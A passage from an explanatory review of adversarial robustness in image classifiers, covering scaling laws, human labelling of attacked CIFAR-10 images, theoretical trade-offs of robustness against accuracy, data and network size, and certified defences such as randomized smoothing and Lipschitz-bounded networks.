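The formula predicts well for conditions close to those it was fitted on. It predicted the losses for two sets of synthetic images that the researchers had left out when fitting the effect of image quality. It also implied that earlier networks were too large for their data sets, so the team trained one with 79 million parameters. This network scored 71.59%, nearly a percentage point more than Zekai Wang's network of 267 million parameters, and took about the same amount of computing to train.

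The predicted plateau is much less certain. The largest run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and 10³⁰ is four billion times as many. When the formula is extrapolated that far, a small error in an exponent greatly changes the prediction.

The prediction also depends on the type of formula. For 10²⁵ operations and images from one of the better generators, the three formulas that Bartoldson and colleagues tried predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The most optimistic formula has no constant term like E, so it predicts no plateau. The two formulas with such a term predict accuracy ceilings of 90% and 87% for perfect images.

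The scaling-law experiments covered only WideResNets trained in one way. Wu and colleagues' transformer did better than the record WideResNet despite being trained on fewer distinct images of slightly lower quality, so a change of design can shift the curve. The scaling law is good evidence that adding computing power to the 2024 method brings diminishing returns, but it is weak evidence about where any ceiling lies and cannot rule out a better method. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient training and better network designs.

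### Images that no longer fit their labels

Part of the ceiling may come from the test, if perturbations within the limit can change what a picture shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, including about 630 that it had also misclassified before the attack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the clean ones, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions.

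On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and each did at least 21% worse on them than on the clean versions. If they had labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one confident person, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers chose the same wrong label as the network. One picture of a horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The other 61% no longer showed any clear object.

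Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The standard score therefore understates the network's performance, but the network still misclassifies about one valid image in five.

The study was small, and all three people belonged to the research team. They also got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong, so the attack did not cause all their mistakes. On the other hand, they never labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, and might have got some of those wrong. The attack was also aimed at the network, and one designed to fool people could have fooled them more often.

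Bartoldson and colleagues took the closeness of the human score (90.46%) to the predicted plateau (90%) as support for both figures. The support is weak because the plateau assumes perfect synthetic images and the human score depends on which network the attack targeted. They cite earlier work showing that images made to fool robust networks are also more likely to fool people. As networks improve, attacks on them may therefore produce more invalid images, and the highest achievable score could fall.

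A network that matched the human score might still classify images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust ImageNet networks predicted people's choices no better than chance on images designed to make those networks disagree with one another.

### How much progress is this?

Adversarially trained networks score much higher on the fixed test than they used to, and these gains have mostly held up under attacks adapted to the network.

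The result is still poor as security. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, yet an attacker who keeps to the usual limit can make the record network misclassify about one picture in four. An attacker who can choose among ten random pictures has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

Bunzel reported in July 2026 that the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024. Wu and colleagues published a higher CIFAR-10 score in 2025 that the ranking does not include, so the lack of new leaders does not show that the method has reached its limit. The computing required is a likely reason for the lack, since even a tenfold increase would probably add only two or three points. The invalid images also make a higher score harder to interpret and perhaps less attractive to pursue.

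Researchers may also have moved on to other systems. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), for example, cites the vision results as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution, then studies scaling in language models. A general shift of effort is plausible but unproven. If it happened, the lack of new records is better evidence of what researchers chose to work on than of how robust an image classifier could become.

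## Whether robustness must cost accuracy, data or size

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on record labels slightly fewer clean images correctly than an undefended network. It has 366 million parameters and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. Separate theorems show that robustness can require lower clean accuracy, more training data or a larger network, but they all make assumptions about the data that photographs may not satisfy.

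### Accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a kind of data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, d weak features and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

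With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, one weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean of the average to −0.03y and reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

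Combining the features does not avoid the problem. After the attack, an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. Unaltered inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. Under attack, 95% of inputs look like this, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19%. In general, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

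δ · p/(1 − p).

A classifier that is 96% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack. More training data cannot raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the data distribution.

The theorem assumes an attacker who can make one class look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether this is possible with real images by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, 2020). The table leaves out a few duplicated or very noisy images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

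| Images | Closest two training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

An attacker who altered two CIFAR-10 pictures to bring them closer together would shrink the gap between them by only 0.062. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are farther apart than that, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

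Yang and colleagues' measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test. In a sample of 60,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, any two inputs with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The attacker can change each feature by only 0.06, yet no classifier for that distribution is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not whole classes, and that very similar pictures of different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. Human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier is possible, if people are robust within these limits.

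Tsipras and colleagues also made a weaker claim, which holds even if such a classifier exists. Today's networks get some of their accuracy from non-robust features, so training that stops them from using those features will lower their accuracy unless they learn something equally useful instead.

### Choosing a balance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a network makes under attack into two parts:

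robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary. Their CIFAR-10 network has a robust error of 46.92% by RobustBench's figures, made up of a natural error of 15.08% and a boundary error of 31.84%.

Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part. It minimises the average of

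L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where the maximum is over all perturbations within the limit. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the network's answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. It does not use the label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images. The user sets the balance by choosing 1/λ. These are the results for a small CIFAR-10 network under a 20-step attack:

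| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The loss of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained is small at first and then grows. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raises robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

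Zhang and colleagues also gave an example in which a classifier must trade accuracy against robustness. Points lie on a line, and the correct label alternates from one interval of length ε to the next. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same label has natural and robust errors of 50%.

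The table does not show that robustness must reduce accuracy. It describes one network trained on one set of images, and the record network beats every row on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues improved both with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, dropout raised clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7% and accuracy under a ten-step attack from 48.6% to 52.3%.

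### Data

A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn from limited data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two bell-shaped clouds of points.

Suppose each point has 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other and a standard deviation of 5. A learner multiplies a single example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the correct value, 1, plus noise that is typically five times larger. On clean inputs the noise mostly cancels out, and the classifier is more than 99.9% accurate. But an attacker can exploit every weight, including its noise, and attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 cut accuracy to about 47%. If the learner instead averages 25 such products, the noise in each weight shrinks to a fifth, and accuracy is almost 100% even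 under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this kind of gap. With d features and noise scaled so that one example is enough for high clean accuracy, the number of examples needed for robustness is at least of the order of

ε²√d / log d,

and ε²√d is enough, again up to a constant. For a fixed ε, four times as many features therefore require roughly twice as many examples. The constants are unknown, so the theorem gives no figure for CIFAR-10.

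The gap also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second case in which every feature is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But rounding each feature to the nearer value before classifying removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robustness was much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

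Prach and Lampert found a far larger gap. In their construction, a learner has 50,000 training examples, each with 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1, which gives about 4.2 million combinations, and the label of each combination is in effect random. The last feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. Reading that sign gives 100% clean accuracy, but an attacker can set the feature to zero. The learner must then rely on the other 22 features, and it has seen labels for at most 1.2% of their combinations. Its average robust accuracy is below 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

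A complete list of the combinations and their labels would be a perfectly robust classifier for these data. The classes are also far apart, since any two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one feature. So even if Yang and colleagues are right about how images are separated, it may not be possible to learn a robust classifier from the images available.

CIFAR-10 resembles this construction in a milder form. Prach and Lampert ranked the 3,072 independent directions in which its images vary by how much of the variance each accounts for. The top 16 account for 72%, but an ordinary network given only those classified about 43% of test images correctly. A network given only the directions after the first 512, which account for about 2% of the variance, reached about 85% accuracy. When the images kept only the top 16 directions and those after the first 512, ordinary training reached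 86% accuracy, while robust training reached 35% robust accuracy.

Networks also fit attacked training images much better than attacked test images. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points to the share of test images on which they could prove their networks robust. These results and the large gains from synthetic images are good evidence that a shortage of data limits robust networks on CIFAR-10. They do not show that the gap in the number of examples needed is as large as in either theorem.

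More data does not always reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew. Adversarial examples add useful variety to a small training set, but with more images, ordinary training can make better use of fragile patterns that adversarial training discourages.

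### Size

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gave a lower bound on the size of a smooth model. Bubeck and Sellke measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance t never changes the output by more than L × t. If a network outputs +1 on an image and its predicted label changes when the output reaches 0, a perturbation must have length at least 1/L to fool it.

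Suppose a model has p parameters and fits n training examples with d values each, including some of the noise in their labels. If the inputs are scaled to a length of about 1, the law states that L is at least of the order of

√(nd/p).

The model therefore needs about nd parameters to keep L near 1, whereas about n are enough to fit the labels if smoothness doesn't matter. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 values each. Ignoring constants, a model with 60,000 parameters would have an L of at least 28, and reducing L to 1 would take about 47 million parameters.

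The proof starts from the fact that, in many high-dimensional spaces, a smooth function has almost the same value at nearly every point. This is the concentration of measure behind the geometric theorems. Such a function is therefore unlikely to be near +1 on half of a random set of points and near −1 on the rest. For one function chosen in advance, the chance of matching n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so it is likely to include a matching one only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

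The argument depends on noise in the labels. If the labels followed a simple, smooth rule, a small model could fit every example. Random errors follow no rule, so a model has to memorise them, and doing this smoothly takes many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a designer might avoid needing so many parameters by stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise.

Smoothness is also a stronger requirement than robustness in the usual sense. The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including regions that contain no photographs. A model can fit noisy labels and still be almost flat at typical points, so the law does not rule out a small network that resists attack on most images. Smoothness also does not guarantee good results on new images. To show that about nd parameters are enough, Bubeck and Sellke constructed a model that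 stores every training example and surrounds it with a smooth bump. That model is smooth and fits the training data perfectly, but it outputs zero for any input far from all the stored examples.

They called the link between fitting the training data smoothly and being robust on new data a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proved part of it: a sufficiently smooth model that fits noise in its training labels must do worse under attack on new data than on its training data. This result still doesn't give a minimum size for a robust image classifier.

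The law also assumes that the data are spread out enough for concentration of measure. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that assumption, and the bound weakened to √(n/p). About n parameters might be enough under this bound, although the theorem does not guarantee it. They note that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, although nd would suggest that 154 million parameters are needed. They kept the assumption of noisy labels, which is realistic given an estimate they cite that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited data sets are wrong.

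Bubeck and Sellke tried to allow for structure in real images by replacing d with a smaller "effective dimension". For MNIST they used values from 15 to 150, which implies that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times the one billion in AdvXL. Bubeck and Sellke called these comparisons "highly speculative", and because the range of possible dimensions is so wide, rough agreement on MNIST is weak support for their theory.

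Another argument for size does not depend on memorising noise. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that even when classes are well separated, a low robust error on new data can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, though a far smaller network is enough for a low robust error on the training set. Nakkiran has also suggested that adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy because they are too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) contrasts this view with the idea that the loss is intrinsic to adversarial training.

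Network size does not currently seem to be the main constraint on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert's networks could fit the whole training set robustly but still did badly on test images, so a larger network would have had little more to learn from the training set. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once the training set is much bigger.

### The measured cost in accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model on each image set and then against an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

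| Test | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against the best model | Loss against a matched design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often had better designs and much more training data. Bunzel also calculated the losses against models labelled as trained without extra data, but some of those labels are wrong. The best ImageNet model on that list, for example, is CoCa, which was trained on billions of additional images.

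Comparing each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design is fairer, but the matches are often approximate. Bunzel found matches for 184 of the robust models, but 94 of those matches were only related designs. With exact matches alone, the average accuracy losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Two robust models were each about 0.4 points more accurate than their matches. The averages include many early models, and the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ limit are only 5.9 points behind the best ordinary one.

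The record CIFAR-10 network's estimated loss of accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary network it is compared with. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the 94.78% of RobustBench's undefended network. But that network is much smaller and was trained without extra images, and Bunzel's reference figure for the undefended network's design is 96.0%. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%, and the robust network makes more than twelve times as many errors on clean images as that model. Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the record network's own design, so the exact amount of accuracy lost to adversarial training is unknown.

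Two other entries in the ranking, each combining an ordinary network with a robust one, have higher clean accuracy than the undefended network, at 95.19% and 95.23%. Their robust accuracies are 69.71% and 68.06%. The loss of clean accuracy has also shrunk as robustness has improved. Mądry and colleagues' network was 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than the undefended one, while the far more robust record network lost much less. This suggests that the early trade-off was not a fixed law, although better designs and extra data account for some of the improvement.

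### Which costs are necessary?

| Cost | What the theorems assume | Evidence from images |
|---|---|---|
| Lower clean accuracy | The attacker can make many inputs of one class look like another | Nearly all robust networks pay it, but the cost has fallen |
| More data | Clean classification needs few examples, and its best clues are fragile or noisy | Robust accuracy rises steadily with more images |
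| A larger network | The network fits noisy labels and is smooth everywhere, or the robust rule is very complex | Larger networks do somewhat better, but no minimum size is known |

None of these theorems proves that a classifier of ordinary photographs must lose accuracy, train on more data or be larger to be robust at the usual perturbation limits. The case for needing more data is the strongest, because robust accuracy is much higher on training images than on test images, and extra images reliably narrow that gap. Current robust networks do lose accuracy on clean images, but much of that loss could come from having too little data. The case for needing a larger network is the weakest, because the best-known theorem concerns networks that memorise errors in their labels, which a robust classifier doesn't need to do.

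## What provable guarantees achieve

A certified defence comes with a proof that the network is robust to every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing a network against known attacks cannot prove this, even if they all fail.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a classifier f at an input x is a radius r such that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

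A provable guarantee applies to one input, one way of measuring perturbations and one maximum perturbation size. For example, an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 usually gives no protection against rotating the image.

This definition does not involve the true label. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every image "frog" has a certificate of unlimited radius for every image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a radius of at least ε. If a network has a certified accuracy of 60% and gets 70% right under attack, its true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%.

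Outside a test, nobody knows the true labels, and an adversarial example can have a certificate too, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper critical of how researchers present certificates. This matters less if the attacker keeps to the limit. If an attacker moves an image by at most 0.5 and the altered image has a certificate of 0.5, the original is inside the certified region, so the classifier gives both images the same label and the attack has not changed it. But real attackers need not keep to the limit, and Cullen and colleagues also warn that published certificates can guide an attacker's search.

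### Bounds and search

One way to get a certificate is to work out every value that a network's scores could take. Suppose a unit has inputs of 0.5 and 0.4, computes

2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5,

and applies a ReLU. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5. The result is at least 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2 and at most 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. The ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the unit's output is between 0 and 0.4. Interval bound propagation repeats this step for every unit in every layer. If the lowest possible score for one label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no perturbation within the limit can change the answer.

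The intervals are often too wide because the method treats units as independent. Suppose a second unit always has the same output as the first, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always 0, but the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors build up over many layers, so the method can fail to certify a robust network. Other methods track some of the relations between units, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

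An exact search avoids these errors by checking the on and off cases of each uncertain unit separately. With 30 uncertain units there are up to a billion combinations, and no known method is fast in every case. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Researchers who certify against ℓ∞ attacks still use small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) used a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, whereas the adversarially trained record holder has 94 layers.

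### Networks with bounded slope

A cheaper method limits the network's Lipschitz constant, L, which caps how far the list of scores can move for each unit of distance the input moves. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. It shrinks fastest when the highest score falls and the second rises by the same amount, and then it shrinks by √2 times the distance the scores have moved. The answer therefore cannot change within a radius of

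r = margin / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.5, the customary ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10.

This formula gives a radius close to zero for an ordinary network. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing L exactly is NP-hard, so researchers use the product of the layers' constants as an upper bound, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. With their bound of about 800,000, a margin of 10 would give a radius below 0.00001. A large margin also doesn't protect a network by itself. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 picture, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same picture.

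Designers keep L at 1 by using layers that never magnify differences. Orthogonal matrices, for example, preserve the distances between points, as rotations do. The layers' constants multiply, so a stack of such layers still has L = 1 at any depth. Training then has to produce large margins, usually with a loss that penalises any margin below √2 · ε.

These constraints long kept the networks small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with up to two billion parameters. They proved that a single-channel convolution can preserve all distances only if it is a shift, with or without a change of sign, and they replaced convolutions with shifts of the image. Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

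Software can also give a false guarantee even when the theorem behind it is valid. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program for computing such certificates. For a network with tiny weights, rounding errors led the program to compute a slope of 0, which implies that no perturbation of any size can change the answer, but the network was easy to fool. They wrote a replacement that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

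### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method, randomized smoothing, works with any classifier f. To classify an image, it makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the label that f gives most often. The certificate applies to this new majority-vote classifier, not to f.

With two classes, the radius follows from the share p of noisy copies that f labels "dog". An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The number of copies that change label depends on f, so the proof considers the worst f possible. Cohen and colleagues showed that this is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. A share p of the copies is on the "dog" side, which puts the boundary at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ again converts a share into standard deviations. More than half of the copies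 stay on that side until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, so the certified radius is

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this gives 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

Ford and colleagues used this formula for linear classifiers, but for a smoothed classifier it gives a guaranteed minimum distance for any f. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top label's share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these shares alone.

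Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so they estimated it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and choose the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this value is above one half, use it in the formula. Otherwise, give no answer.

Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security is critical. But if every copy gets the same label, cutting the risk to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius.

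The computing time is a more serious objection. On a graphics card of the time, computing a certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Labelling a photograph without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the method then gave no answer for 12% of photographs.

The noise also reduces accuracy. The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. Stronger noise allows larger certificates but hides more detail. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

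### Why smoothing does badly under ℓ∞ limits

An ℓ∞ attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to ε, so the perturbation can have a length of up to √3,072 × ε, or about 55.4ε. The radius of 1.16 in the example therefore covers ε = 1.16/55.4 ≈ 0.021, or about 5/255. The usual limit of 8/255 needs a radius of 1.74.

The gap is much wider for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. A radius of 1.16 covers a change of less than one brightness step in every pixel, while the usual 4/255 limit needs a radius of about 6.1. With σ = 1, certifying that radius would require the classifier to give the same label to more than ten billion noisy copies of one photograph.

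Choosing a different kind of noise does not help much, because bell-curve noise is already close to the best possible. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) found in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that, to certify a radius of ε, the noise on almost every pixel value must have a standard deviation of at least the order of ε√d. Ignoring constants, that is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which would swamp an image whose values only run from 0 to 1.

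These results concern what smoothing can prove and do not rule out classifiers that are robust to ℓ∞ attacks. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives a similar limit for methods that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise. A method that used more information about the classifier might avoid this limit.

### How much researchers can certify

The largest jump in certified accuracy came from better denoising. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, added the usual noise to each copy, used a diffusion model to remove it, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because smoothing works with any f, including the denoiser and classifier combined. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 rose from 57% to 71.1%.

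The method ran the diffusion model for one step instead of the many used to generate images. One step left the image blurry but mostly faithful, while many steps made it sharper but could invent details and turn one object into another. Under heavy noise, even one step caused such errors, and at a limit of 3 the method certified only 13.1% of photographs, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method.

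Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reduced this problem by searching for the noise that produced the most misleading denoised images and training the classifier on those images. The table compares certified accuracy at the same ℓ2 limits, with LipNeXt's results in the last column. Hu and colleagues tested slightly different limits on CIFAR-10, so two entries are bounds.

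| Images and ℓ2 limit | Smoothing, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | Denoiser with harder training, 2025 | Bounded slope, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 69.6% | at least 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43.0% | 65.5% | 62.8% | at most 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22.0% | 35.5% | 46.6% | – |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% | – |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% | 22.4% |
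| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% | – |

The 2025 gains are less certain than they look. The ImageNet figures come from 100 images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images and a limit of 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues reran the 2022 method and got 42.8%, compared with the 35.5% originally reported. The new training improved on the reported figure by about 11 points but on the rerun by only about 4.

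Newer papers do not always improve on these figures. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached 48.7% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.75 and 38.1% on ImageNet at 1.5. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% and 32.7% at the same limits, although it also reports beating every method in its comparison.

LipNeXt is the best of the bounded-slope networks. On CIFAR-10, it has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a limit of 0.14. Synthetic training images helped here too, raising the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter version from 43.3% to 54.9% at a limit of 0.42. On ImageNet, however, its certified accuracy of 22.4% at a limit of 1.0 is below the 37% that smoothing achieved in 2019. Doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added only 1.3 points.

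Bounded-slope networks are fast because one run gives both the label and an exact certificate. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues' system processed 825 noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images a second on a data-centre chip, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. That is too slow for a vehicle that has to brake. Certifying the whole test set once would take two weeks on one chip.

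Recent work has reduced the computation required. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single model to do the work of the denoiser and the classifier. On ImageNet, it needed about 85 times less computation to run than diffusion-based methods, and its certified accuracy was 5.3% higher on average. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) is 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion-based systems, but less accurate.

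### Consequences for the dispute

Despite the long record of broken defences, certified defences hold against any future attack within the limits of their certificates. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet certificates from 2019, for example, are still valid, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.

Certificates are also evidence against the strongest form of the geometric view. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem implies that if the images of each class were spread evenly over all possible images, no classifier for ten classes could be right on more than about 16% of images under attack at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 test images at that limit, so real images cannot be spread that evenly. Adversarial examples might still be unavoidable at larger limits.

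The guarantees still cover only small changes. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 2/255. Even a certificate of 1.0, which none of these methods achieves for half of the test pictures, covers less than 5/255. The best adversarially trained network classifies almost 74% of pictures correctly under attack at 8/255, but this accuracy is not proven.

Part of this gap comes from the proofs rather than the networks. Interval bounds treat related units as independent, and the smoothing proof assumes the worst possible base classifier. A low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network is easy to fool.

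Better proofs would not solve the problem of choosing the right limit. Tramèr and colleagues' certified MNIST network kept its answer, as the certificate guaranteed, even when people agreed that the digit had changed. Researchers can write proofs for other kinds of change if they can define a suitable distance. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that hold for up to a given number of edits by an attacker. But no one has yet defined a distance that covers any change that leaves a dog looking like a dog.

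## Whether human vision has the same weakness

People who look at the altered photograph of a panda still see a panda. Many researchers infer that networks recognise animals in a worse way than people do. Step by step, the argument is:

1. These perturbations do not fool people.
2. People and networks do the same task.
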